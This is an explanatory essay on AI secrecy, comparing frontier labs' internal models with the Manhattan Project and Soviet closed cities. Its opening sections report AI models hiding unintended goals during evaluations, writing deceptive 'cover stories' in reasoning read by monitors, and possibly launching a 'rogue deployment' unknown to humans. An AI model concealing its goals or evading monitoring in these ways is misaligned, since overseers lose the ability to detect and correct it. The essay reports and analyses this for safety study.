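# How extreme secrecy affects the speed and safety of AI development

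## What would an extremely secret AI project be, and why build one?

An extremely secret AI project tries to build advanced AI while hiding its methods, its progress or, at the extreme, its existence from outsiders. Nobody has publicly documented a project of the most extreme kind, so the evidence comes from similar cases, mainly the secret weapons programmes of the twentieth century and the AI companies that already withhold their best systems.

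Writers on AI risk discuss extremely secret AI projects for two reasons. Some fear that a company or state will secretly build a very powerful system and be accountable to nobody for it. Others imagine that a dangerous AI already holds power and that people have to build a rival without its knowledge.

### What the project would be building

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, then adjusts them further by rewarding the model for completing tasks. Training takes a great deal of compute, the processing power of specialised chips, and so does running the finished model for many users. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which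 are then called open-weight models, but the leading companies mostly keep theirs secret.

Developers set a model's weights only indirectly, through training, so they have to test the model to find out what they have made. These tests are called evaluations. Some measure capability, such as whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software, and others measure conduct, such as whether it stays within the permissions its users gave it.

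Alignment concerns an AI's conduct. An aligned AI has the goals and limits its developers meant it to have, and keeps them in new situations. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, whether or not they have noticed. Having a "goal" here means steering towards some outcome across many different circumstances, and does not imply feelings or an inner life.

In the AI Futures Project's April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes several ways an AI system can fail to have the goals its makers intended. It may pick up goals nobody wanted and fail to pick up some that its makers did want. It may have the right goals only while it holds a certain belief, and lose them when circumstances change that belief. Or it may have learned a concept slightly different from its makers' concept, with the difference becoming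 apparent only late. Kokotajlo also includes systems that do exactly what their makers intended, where the makers overlooked the consequences or were themselves reckless. This is broader than the definition above, and one could equally call those cases human failures.

Misalignment differs from an ordinary engineering fault because the system may hide it. In Kokotajlo's comparison, when a test rocket explodes, the engineers know that something went wrong and correct their simulations before the next launch. Many AI faults are like this. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model designed to work on its own for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company's existing evaluations had not captured the behaviour, but staff monitoring the model saw the problem, paused access, wrote new evaluations and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

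Kokotajlo separates failures of that sort from failures in which the system tries to prevent people from noticing and fixing them. There is reason to expect some of the second kind, because a system that pursues an unintended outcome will usually get less of it if its developers find out and retrain it. Concealment therefore helps with almost any unintended goal. To conceal its goal, the system needs only enough evaluation awareness (the ability to recognise a test) to behave well while someone is looking.

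There is already some second-hand evidence of concealment. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said researchers had seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning entirely, or write a deceptive "cover story" in the step-by-step reasoning that human monitors read. Giving a misleading explanation is not the same as having a hidden long-term goal, but it does make a clean test result weaker evidence about an AI than it would be about a rocket valve.

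### Four things that "secrecy" runs together

People who call a project secret may have any of four conditions in mind, and each can occur without the rest.

Compartmentalization means dividing a project so that each person knows only what their own task requires. Public projects can be compartmentalized too. In a double-blind drug trial, for example, the doctors do not know which patients receive the drug, even though the sponsor registers the trial publicly and publishes the results.

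Isolation cuts a project off from outside researchers, publications and criticism. It can happen without secrecy, compartmentalization or time pressure, as when sanctions keep a country's scientists from foreign journals and conferences.

Concealment means hiding the project's existence. A start-up in "stealth mode" hides from the press and competitors, but its few staff may all know the whole plan, read everything others publish and have no particular deadline.

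A project can be under intense time pressure without being secret. In 2020, the developers of the Covid-19 vaccines worked under about as much time pressure as any scientists ever have, but they worked in public, and outside researchers scrutinized the trial data.

In practice one condition tends to bring on another. Concealment produces isolation, because people who must not admit that their project exists cannot present it at conferences, and the fear of discovery makes them hurry. But each condition does different damage. Compartmentalization stops colleagues from catching each other's mistakes, isolation stops outsiders from catching them, concealment restricts what a project can buy and whom it can hire, and haste leaves less time for testing. A historical project that was compartmentalized but rich and well connected is therefore weak evidence of what isolation would do to a poor one.

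### Three grades of secret project

Secrecy is always secrecy from somebody, and it matters a great deal whether that somebody could stop the work.

In the mildest form of secrecy, a company withholds its newest model. The public knows that the company exists and roughly what it is doing, and can buy its older products. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had finished training three models since July 2026 and had released none of them by 5 November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

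A classified programme goes further, because a state protects and supplies it while keeping its contents secret. The United States did this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such a programme can take over land, electricity and scientists on a scale that no company can match. It may still fail to hide from its main adversary. Kokotajlo remarks that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

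A covert programme must hide its existence from someone able to stop it. Iraq's attempt to enrich uranium in the 1980s is an example. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq hid its enrichment work from international inspectors. Each purchase and each new building is a risk to such a programme, because discovery can end it.

The step from a classified programme to a covert one is much larger than the step before it. Secrecy is a burden for a project with a state's protection, but a project without that protection needs secrecy to survive, so it has to give up anything that might reveal it, however useful.

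### Why developers hide their work

The most straightforward motive for secrecy is to prevent theft. A thief who takes a model's weights gets the product of the whole training effort, and one who learns the methods can train their own model faster. A company may also want to keep information from commercial rivals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what a company might give away by describing how it uses its own models: its workflows, its allocation of resources, and the existence of a new training run. News that one company had shifted much of its compute to internal research could also push its competitors to do the same.

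Developers may also fear the public and the government. In the AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of any project close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) will try to keep it quiet for longer than usual. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks these leaders will want to avoid a backlash and general chaos, and may privately fear that someone will shut them down or slow them down.

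Safety can also be a sincere motive for secrecy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company was withholding details of what was speeding up its research because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. The second reason, if correct, serves everyone and not just Anthropic, but outsiders who cannot see the details cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could itself use published information about safeguards to get around them.

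However, a company that shows nobody its best work will find it harder to attract customers, investors and staff. This helps explain why commercial secrecy has so far been partial.

### How secret frontier development already is

Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, now use those models in their own research before anyone outside the company can. This makes a hidden system more important than a shelved product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the systems a company runs privately help determine what it will sell later and when.

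The law covers companies' internal use of AI only in part. California's statute SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice asks developers to describe how they use a model to build others. Charnock and colleagues find that neither specifies what companies should disclose about internal deployments or make public. *Internal Deployment Gaps* adds that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is so blurred that a working internal system could escape the rules altogether. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says it is unclear whether companies test internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they sell, and concludes that companies are more likely to discover faults in internal systems only after something has failed. OpenAI's experience in July fits that conclusion, though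 it was fairly benign because staff were watching when the fault appeared.

Even so, the companies are far from completely secret. In the first half of 2026, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR could reach and publish this finding only because the four competing companies gave it access.

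The public learns less from such visits than the visitors do. In the autumn METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say that evidence had been redacted. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

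Outside review still made a difference. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public and a private version, and METR had access to both. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

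OpenAI has become more open on at least one point. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, published its internal measurements of how well successive models predict text before any later training, and proposed the measure as a basis for shared limits on development. He conceded that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, companies normally treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets, and no comparable ones are available from other laboratories.

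### The gap between internal and public models

In April 2025 Kokotajlo guessed, without giving data, that the public announcement of a frontier capability typically comes roughly three to nine months after the capability first exists. By late 2026 some cases can be compared with his guess, though none is a perfect test.

The three unreleased Anthropic models come closest to a test. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express reports that their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. If METR's report of 5 November counts as the announcement, the delay was between three and a little over four months for Model 2, which is at the lower end of Kokotajlo's range, about one to three months for Model 3, and at most about two months for Model 4. The true delays are probably somewhat longer, since a model can acquire a capability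 well before its training ends.

Other cases suggest that the public now sometimes learns what a model can do before its release. Charnock and colleagues record that Anthropic published benchmark results for its Mythos model, and disclosed a leap in its ability to attack computer systems, before releasing it. By then the company's staff had already used the model widely. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to generate hundreds of mathematical proofs, and that unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public learned of those capabilities from their results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the figures Pachocki published show a further step from GPT-6.2 to OpenAI's next internal model.

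If we measure the delay until the public hears that a capability exists, the guess is roughly right for one model but looks too long for several others. The delay until the public can use or examine the capability may be growing. Mills's sources describe a debate at both companies about permanently reserving future frontier models for internal use, because staff doubt that anyone can control them. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is correct and a fair objection to treating non-release as a safety measure in itself.

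The gap also distorts how outsiders see progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The internal models make it hard to argue that the pace has not changed apart from one jump at Mythos, but Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could still defend that view.

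### The hardest case

All of these projects operate in a world where humans are in charge and discovery can bring nothing worse than a human response. In the hardest case, the project faces an entrenched AI, which is a misaligned AI that already holds lasting power and can watch for and suppress rivals. Some people want to displace or at least constrain it, conclude that only another AI could do so, and try to build this counter-AI in secret.

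This is a thought experiment, and much depends on how closely the entrenched AI watches. If it sees everything, the project fails immediately. If it hardly looks, the builders are no worse off than a classified programme with a small budget. The interesting cases lie in between, where the AI is capable but has blind spots. The builders then face all four conditions of secrecy at once. They have to divide the work so that one captured member cannot betray the rest. They cannot publish anything or invite an evaluator like METR to examine their models. They have to obtain chips and electricity without leaving a pattern in the records that a capable AI could recognise, and they have to work quickly.

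A secret project has reason to hurry, because delay gives others more time to discover it. If the risk of discovery were 3 per cent each month, to take an illustrative figure, the project would have about a 48 per cent chance (0.97^24) of staying hidden for two years. If secrecy made the work take twice as long, that chance would fall to about 23 per cent.

For such a plan to make sense, the project would have to finish before it was discovered and while its product could still make a difference. The product would also have to be aligned, or the builders would have replaced one misaligned system with another. These requirements are in tension, because searching for hidden goals takes time and goes better with outside critics, and the builders would have little time and few critics.

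## Did compartmentalization slow the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project is the best-known example of a large secret project that finished quickly. The US Army took over the country's atomic research in 1942, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. The project's commander strictly compartmentalized the work, so people who expect a secret AI project to move fast can point to it as a precedent.

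Some of the project's scientists believed they would have finished sooner under looser secrecy rules. The rules probably did slow the work, especially in the years before the Army took over, but nobody can say by how much. The project also had money, staff and protection that people working in hiding would lack.

### How Groves divided the work

General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, ran the project from 17 September 1942. He says in his memoir that each member "thoroughly understood his part in our total effort — that, and nothing more" (excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his*, 2025).

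According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors and needed Groves's permission to travel between sites (the main ones were in Illinois, Tennessee, Washington state and New Mexico). Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes a system of coloured badges in which construction workers and junior engineers usually wore red or blue and knew little beyond their own task, while senior scientists wore white and generally knew that the goal was a bomb. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, censors inspected all mail. Groves preferred talking to writing because, as he says in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 6*, anything on paper became a "security hazard".

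Groves had two reasons for these rules, the obvious one being security. President Roosevelt had demanded "absolute secrecy", and the historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the fact that a secret project existed.

Groves's other reason for compartmentalization was to keep people on their own task. In an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral-history collection, he says it was hard to make scientists and engineers stop searching for perfection. He compares the bomb to a new car, whose maker cannot change the shape of a fender two months before the launch. Once the project had chosen a design, he wanted everyone to keep to their own work ("stick to your knitting"). Scientists who hear about every alternative have more reason to reopen settled questions, so compartmentalization also helped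 keep the design fixed.

### What Szilard said it cost

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped Albert Einstein draft the 1939 letter warning Roosevelt about atomic bombs, was working at the project's Chicago laboratory by February 1944. He was deeply unhappy with how the government ran it and wrote out his complaints for a conversation with Vannevar Bush, who had directed the atomic research before the Army took over. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard (1944) objects to secrecy "in the wrong place", meaning between colleagues. He does not oppose secrecy in general, and points out that he and others had pressed for it since March 1939.

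His most serious example dates from 1940. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, a rare form of the metal that is hard to separate from the common form. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi had made measurements relevant to how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, while Harold Urey was working on how to separate it. From the autumn of 1940, officials barred the two groups from discussing their work freely. As Szilard recalls in his reminiscences, "we failed to put two and two together", and no physicist in America could tell the government that a bomb needed only a practical amount of uranium-235. British physicists, who could talk to one another, worked this out, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

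The notes for Bush list several smaller cases. Nobody told Szilard that Urey's group had a supply of a certain uranium compound, so he could not try a cheaper way of making uranium metal until mid-1942. At the engineering company Westinghouse, the men developing a centrifuge to separate uranium could not explain its importance to colleagues whose goodwill they needed to get facilities.

Even approved exchanges of information could go wrong. Du Pont, the chemical company building the plutonium reactors in Washington state, was responsible for the design as a whole, and the Chicago scientists only answered its questions, an arrangement they called the "question-answer game". Szilard imagines someone asking the laboratory how far apart the reactors should stand to be safe. A scientist who knows nothing else about the plan will make the most pessimistic assumptions and answer ten miles. Szilard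 says the builders did plan to space the reactors ten miles apart, on a site that needed 180 miles of roads and 160 miles of railway. He thought scientists who could weigh safety against time and materials would have given a very different answer.

Szilard's notes don't give a total for the time lost to compartmentalization. They give a precise figure for only one delay that he blames directly on it, which involved plutonium, the other possible bomb material. In January 1942 officials told him to stop talking to the physicist Edward Teller, and Szilard calls this "directly responsible for a loss of six months" in realising how important it was to purify plutonium. He thought the largest loss was in better methods that nobody had invented because too few people had the facts, and he conceded that this loss "cannot be objectively evaluated at present".

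Nobody can evaluate it now either, because there was no second Manhattan Project with the same people and money but free discussion to compare it with. Also, a delay in one part of a project delays the whole only if everything else is waiting for that part. The project later switched to a plutonium design that tolerated more impurities, so the six months that Szilard counted may not have delayed the bomb at all.

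The Columbia example is stronger, because atomic research stayed a low priority until officials knew that a bomb was practicable. The restriction began in autumn 1940 and the British warning came in mid-1941, so as a rough upper limit, it delayed the work by less than a year. The actual delay may have been shorter, since money was also scarce and officials who had been slow to act on earlier advice might have been slow again. The physicists had $6,000 for materials in the spring of 1940 and a $40,000 contract that November. The episode ended more than a year before Groves took charge, so it is evidence against compartmentalization but not specifically against his version of it.

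Szilard was not a neutral witness. Officials had excluded him from committees and information because he was a foreigner. Groves called him "a distinct menace to our success" and, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, kept him under surveillance after security officers had recommended stopping. Szilard's technical forecasts were also too pessimistic. He gave the reactors and one of the uranium plants about an even chance of working, and all of them worked.

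Szilard proposed a partial test of his view. If the Germans turned out to have separated uranium by a far better method, the Americans would learn what they had missed. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), reports that the Germans were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. But this is weak evidence against Szilard, because the German government never managed a coherent programme. His suspicion that the Americans had abandoned centrifuges too soon has more support, since centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium, though only after years of further development.

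### The open laboratory inside the fence

Senior scientists at Los Alamos shared information more freely than people elsewhere in the project. The laboratory's director, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that his scientists could not solve hard problems without weekly colloquia and other exchanges. Anyone with a white badge could attend his lectures on the project's progress and main difficulties. The Nuclear Museum stresses that this openness was an exception, limited to the top scientists, and that it stayed "inside the fence". The senior staff were thus isolated from the outside world but not much compartmentalized from one another.

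This arrangement faced its hardest test in 1944, when the laboratory's plan for plutonium failed. The simplest kind of atomic bomb works like a gun, firing one piece of material into another. Measurements showed that plutonium from the reactors contained a form of the metal whose atoms split spontaneously. This could start the reaction before the pieces had fully joined and lose most of the bomb's explosive force. *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts that Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun and turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had already worked on implosion for a considerable time, and Groves remembered him as very enthusiastic about it.

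In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion. He created one new division for the physics of the weapon and another for its explosives, and staffed them with people from across the laboratory. Eleven months later the laboratory tested the bomb successfully.

A fully compartmentalized laboratory probably could not have changed direction so quickly. Robert Serber's introductory lectures of April 1943 had covered the principles of both designs, so people who moved to implosion did not have to learn the basics first. We cannot say how many months the openness saved, because there was no closed laboratory to compare it with. Groves also gave the work top priority and whatever it needed, which would have helped under any secrecy rules.

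Compartmentalization did no harm to the work on the same bomb's detonators. The detonators, which started the implosion, were unreliable, and Groves gave du Pont's ordinary explosives department the task of improving them. He says in his interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project that there was "nothing secret about it". By his estimate, the new detonators cut the chance of failure from that cause from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30,000. An explosives expert can improve a detonator without knowing what it will detonate, but deciding how far apart to put the reactors required facts that other people held.

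This suggests that compartmentalization slows work only a little when someone can specify the task completely, but a lot when people are still working out what the task is. Even a well-specified task can be dangerous if the specification leaves out a hazard, as happened with the storage of enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

### The case for Groves

Groves thought the scientists had been slow before he arrived because nobody was making decisions. Committees ran the work, and he recalled one university group that took vacations and kept academic hours. His own rule was to make a decision whenever waiting would delay the project, no matter how little data he had.

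Groves's favourite illustration also shows the risk of working this way, because his haste saved weeks of argument but nearly left the project without the reactor design it ended up using. In a second interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, he describes arriving in Chicago to find five competing proposals for cooling the reactors. By the end of the morning he had cut them to two, with helium the clear favourite. But du Pont's engineers found serious problems with helium, and early in 1943 the company chose water instead. Szilard says that the Chicago scientists had known about those problems long before. Eugene Wigner, who designed the water-cooled version, had only one engineer helping him in 1942, and by Szilard's account the design was available only because the laboratory had disobeyed a directive.

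Secrecy from the rest of the government helped Groves more clearly than compartmentalization did. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let him make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. With the White House behind him, he could put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes. He also didn't have to explain himself much to his superiors. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, he says that he did not tell them when his engineers could not develop a vital part of a uranium plant, and that nobody should have allowed him to go "freewheeling". His gamble succeeded, but someone running a project this way could hide a failure from its funders until very late.

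Historians have also questioned whether the scientists' frustrations are good evidence of the project's overall speed. Goldberg (1995) observes in *Groves and the Scientists* that histories of the bomb have emphasized the scientists' brilliant work at Los Alamos, where they designed and built the weapons almost from scratch in under three years. Groves understood that this work was only one of many critical components. The project also had to build factories and whole towns, and find the labour and materials for them.

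If Goldberg is right, the scientists' accounts probably exaggerate how much compartmentalization delayed the project. A physicist who could not talk to a colleague in another city felt that restriction every day, and had less reason to notice a shortage of skilled labour in Tennessee. The industrial work was also easier to divide into specified tasks than the scientific work, and many workers learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. However, the factories depended on scientific advice about choices such as how to cool a reactor, and a bad choice could waste months of construction.

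### What a hidden project could copy

The Manhattan Project went from laboratory research to a weapon in about two and a half years, counting from early 1943 as Atomic Archive does. It spent about $2.2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. This shows that a compartmentalized project can be fast when it has enormous resources, but it doesn't show that compartmentalization made the project fast.

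Groves had enough money to guard against his own mistakes. He pursued several ways of making bomb material at once, in case one proved impossible. He built two plants for extracting plutonium when he needed only one, in case radioactive contamination disabled the first, and he recalled that each cost around $50 million. The project also skipped the pilot plants that normally come before full production, which led to shutdowns and a great deal of troubleshooting. One Chicago participant's memoir, *Work on the Manhattan Project, Subsequent Events, and Little Known Facts* (2009), describes a shiny metal doorstop that everyone took for aluminium until he picked it up and found that it was solid platinum. A hidden AI project with barely enough compute for one training run would not have enough left to try a second approach if the first failed.

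It would also struggle to match the staff. Groves notes, in a passage excerpted in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*, that the heads of the three major laboratories at Berkeley, Columbia and Chicago were all Nobel Prize winners. Britain sent scientists to every facility. Recruiting on that scale is possible only when a government can approach people openly, even if it cannot yet tell them what the work is.

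State protection mattered just as much. *Nuclear History, Politics, and Futures from (A)toms-to(Z)oom* (2021) quotes Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, as saying that the general "ruthlessly protected" the project from other government agencies. According to the Chicago memoir, draft boards called up many of the laboratory's young men because its directors could not reveal how essential they were. The Army then enlisted the men and sent them straight back. A covert programme that lost its staff this way would have nobody to ask for their return. Two oceans also protected the Manhattan Project, and no enemy inside the country could bomb its factories or arrest its scientists.

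A project hiding from an entrenched AI could easily adopt some of the practices that worked at Los Alamos. It could brief everyone on the whole problem at the start, hold regular discussions, and give one person the authority to decide. A team of a dozen people might not need compartmentalization at all. But the more openly members share information, the more each of them can reveal if caught or recruited. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British mission at Los Alamos, passed what he learned there to the Soviet Union. The United States still finished its bomb because the Soviets could not stop the work, but an entrenched AI could end a hidden project if one such informer exposed it.

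The small group at Columbia in 1940 may be a better comparison than Los Alamos for a project that chooses to compartmentalize. The group had brilliant people, little money and rules against talking to the colleagues next door, and it missed a conclusion that followed from measurements it had already made. It also suffered from half-hearted official backing, a problem that a determined secret team would not have. But its members learned of their oversight only because physicists in another country were free to work on the same problem and tell them.

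## What did secrecy cost the Soviet closed cities and the state around them?

The Manhattan Project lasted only a few years, so its secrecy rules had little time to accumulate. The Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons scientists in closed cities for more than four decades, inside a state that treated nearly all its business as secret. After that state collapsed in 1991, historians gained access to many of its files and could begin to assess the harm the rules had done.

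The closed cities produced working weapons, so strict secrecy did not prevent good technical work there. The best-documented harms were in the rest of the state, where officials spent a lot of time guarding documents and were afraid to make decisions. The weapons scientists probably had less of this trouble, because the government gave them priority over almost everyone else.

### Life in Arzamas-16

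The best-known closed city was Arzamas-16, now Sarov, which *The politics of nuclear cultural heritage in a closed city* (Rindzevičiūtė, 2025) calls the birthplace of Soviet nuclear weapons. It was one of ten secret nuclear cities, according to NTI's *New Opportunities for Russia's Closed Cities*. The government removed it from maps, and the magazine Russian Life (2020) lists three successive official names (Kremlyov, Arzamas-60 and Arzamas-16) before the town got its old name back in 1995. Other closed cities had non-nuclear purposes. The Soviet Union built dozens of closed cities in the two decades after the Second World War, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017).

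Residents of the closed cities could not travel freely, and foreign colleagues could not visit them. In The Moscow Times' *Security Falters in Decaying Atomic City*, a former Arzamas-16 physicist says of life after the Soviet collapse, "We can travel as we never could before." Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, recalls in *A visit to Russia's secret nuclear labs* that he landed in Arzamas-16 in February 1992, less than two months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

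Secrecy inside the workplace followed a national pattern, which the British economic historian Mark Harrison describes in *Secret Leviathan* (2023). From 1922 every Soviet institution had a "secret department", staffed by party members and supervised by the secret police (called the KGB from 1954). The department controlled secret papers and communications, and the KGB vetted everyone whose job required access to them.

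Soviet scientists also had trouble getting foreign research. In the early 1950s the engineer Vladimir Fridkin designed a photocopier at the Institute of Crystallography, and his colleagues asked him to copy articles from foreign journals. When the KGB noticed, it ordered the institute to dismantle the machine.

The weapons scientists were not completely isolated, though. Andrei Sakharov, who worked at Arzamas-16 from 1950 to 1968, openly published a paper in 1967 on why the universe contains more matter than antimatter. It built on a recent American experiment, so he must have been able to follow foreign physics. But the paper had nothing to do with weapons, and he could not have published his work on bombs or discussed it with outsiders.

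In return, secret workplaces were well supplied by Soviet standards. Harrison (2017) explains in *Secrecy and State Capacity* that their privileged position in the supply system let them get resources when others could not. Ordinary enterprises sought links with them to share the privilege. In Soviet Lithuania, employment in the hundred or so facilities under direct KGB regulation grew by around 10 per cent a year in the 1960s, compared with less than 6 per cent for public employment as a whole.

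### What the cities achieved, and with what help

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Stalin ordered an all-out effort. The scientists at Arzamas-16 had closely copied the American plutonium bomb, using information from Klaus Fuchs and other spies. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved them a year or two. It also let them skip choosing between unproven designs, the stage when Los Alamos had most needed open discussion.

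The hydrogen bomb is better evidence of what the closed cities could do by themselves. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage design in November 1955, three years after the United States, and most historians think Soviet physicists worked out the central idea largely on their own.

The programme also used forced labour. Prisoners under Glavpromstroi, the interior ministry's construction arm, built secret sites for the atomic industry. The programme took materials and skilled people from other parts of an economy still recovering from the war. With a stolen design, prison labour and first claim on a large country's resources, it could succeed even if secrecy slowed it considerably. We therefore can't learn much from the 1949 test about how large the delay was.

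*The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2022) statistically compares Soviet "science cities" today with places that were similar when the government founded the science cities. The science cities are now more innovative and productive, and they have more highly skilled workers, who are better paid. The economists attribute this to persistence and to the advantages of having many skilled people in one place, and they rule out differences in the use of public resources.

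This comparison measures the effects of investment in research, not of secrecy. The science cities received laboratories and scientists and the comparison towns did not, so any harm from secrecy is mixed up with a much larger benefit. In a column for the research network CEPR, the economists present the cities as a case of local innovation policy. Isolating secrecy would require comparing closed science cities with open ones that had similar money, staff and tasks. Even that would be difficult, because political and strategic considerations largely determined where the cities went, as Schweiger and colleagues write in the working-paper version.

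### How the secrecy tax worked

The state's paperwork allows a more direct measurement. Harrison uses the term "secrecy tax" for the effort an organisation spends on complying with its own secrecy rules. It resembles a sales tax because officials had to make this effort each time a secret document changed hands, but it raised no revenue.

*Accounting for Secrets* (Harrison, 2013) describes how offices tracked a secret document from typing to burning. A typist made a fixed number of copies and recorded on the back of the last page how many there were, where each would go and who had typed them. The sender's office entered the document in a ledger when it left, and the recipient's office entered it in another when it arrived. Important offices checked all their secret papers every month, and two officials had to sign the result. When an office changed hands, the old and new officials both signed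 a list of everything in it. Two or more officers signed a certificate when they burned the document.

All of these ledgers, lists and certificates were secret, so officials had to log them, check them and account for their destruction. This produced more secret records that needed the same treatment. When one department of the Lithuanian KGB was handed over in June 1965, its contents were listed in a secret inventory, which would itself be listed in the next one. The contents included about 1,400 pages of documents in files and about 2,600 pages of ledgers recording correspondence.

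From Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's, American rules avoided this multiplication. A reference to a classified document was classified only if it revealed the secret.

The KGB's own staff noticed the burden of secrecy. In 1974 Lithuanian KGB officers reported that 1.3 million secret items had passed in and out of their offices the year before, which Harrison calculates was about 1,000 per employee. The officers urged unit leaders to cut unnecessary correspondence, but Harrison found no sign that anyone took specific measures.

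### How heavy was it?

Harrison estimated the size of the tax from a digital catalogue of the Lithuanian KGB's archive. He left out the files on individual cases and sorted the management files by keywords in their descriptions. Of the 1,003 management files from 1954 to 1982, 34 per cent concerned the handling of secret files. Ordinary police work came next, at 20 per cent.

For comparison, Harrison estimated that the US Departments of Defense, State and Justice spent $5.7 billion on protecting classified information in 2010, or 3.1 per cent of their $184.6 billion in labour costs. The Lithuanian share is about eleven times as large.

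Harrison warns against relying on this ratio. The figures come from different periods, because nobody has compiled comparable American figures for the Cold War. The Lithuanian figure is also a share of surviving files, while the American one is a share of spending, in which computer security is the largest item. A share of files matches a share of effort only if all activities generated paper at the same rate, and Harrison writes that "we have no idea" whether they did. For example, an investigation that takes months may leave a single file, while a ledger entry takes minutes to write.

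The archive may not be representative either. Officials probably burned most of the ledgers, in which case 34 per cent is too low for the KGB. The figure would probably be too high for the whole Soviet state, since most ministries had more unclassified business than the secret police did. Harrison does not extend it that far, and in *Costing secrecy* (2015) he calls the American comparison "highly preliminary". It seems safe to conclude that much of the Lithuanian KGB's office work went into guarding secrets, but not that the Soviet state spent a third of its effort this way.

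### The camps that could not give their address

Secrecy also does harm by frightening people into behaving differently, which a count of files doesn't measure. After two married biologists, Nina Klyueva and Grigorii Roskin, shared early results on a possible cancer treatment with American specialists, Stalin's government responded with a law on 9 June 1947 that set heavy penalties for disclosing state secrets, even through carelessness. Detailed instructions followed in March 1948, but they were top secret, so officials cleared only for "secret" documents could not read the rules that bound them.

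*Secrecy, Fear, and Transaction Costs* (Harrison, 2012) describes what happened next in the Gulag, the system of forced-labour camps. The camps' locations topped the Gulag's new list of secrets, but the camps had to identify themselves to buy food and fuel, ship goods by rail and pay through the state bank.

By February 1949 the local oil distributor in Moldavia was refusing the camps' orders. The orders had to be secret because they contained a delivery address, and the distributor could accept secret orders only from military units. The ministry had also told the camps to identify themselves by mailbox numbers, and they could not lawfully give the state bank their full names. The bank already had those names in its records and rejected payments that did not match them.

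In September 1949, officials proposed renaming the camps as either "troop units" or numbered "facilities". The ministry's finance staff pointed out that troop units could not have overdrafts, while the camps owed the bank 10.6 billion rubles. A bank official added that everyone knew the bank did not fund troop units, so the new names would draw attention to the camps. The ministry's leaders still approved the troop-unit plan "in principle" in May 1950, but asked for another review and never put it into effect. The minister issued new rules in February 1953, four years after the complaint from Moldavia.

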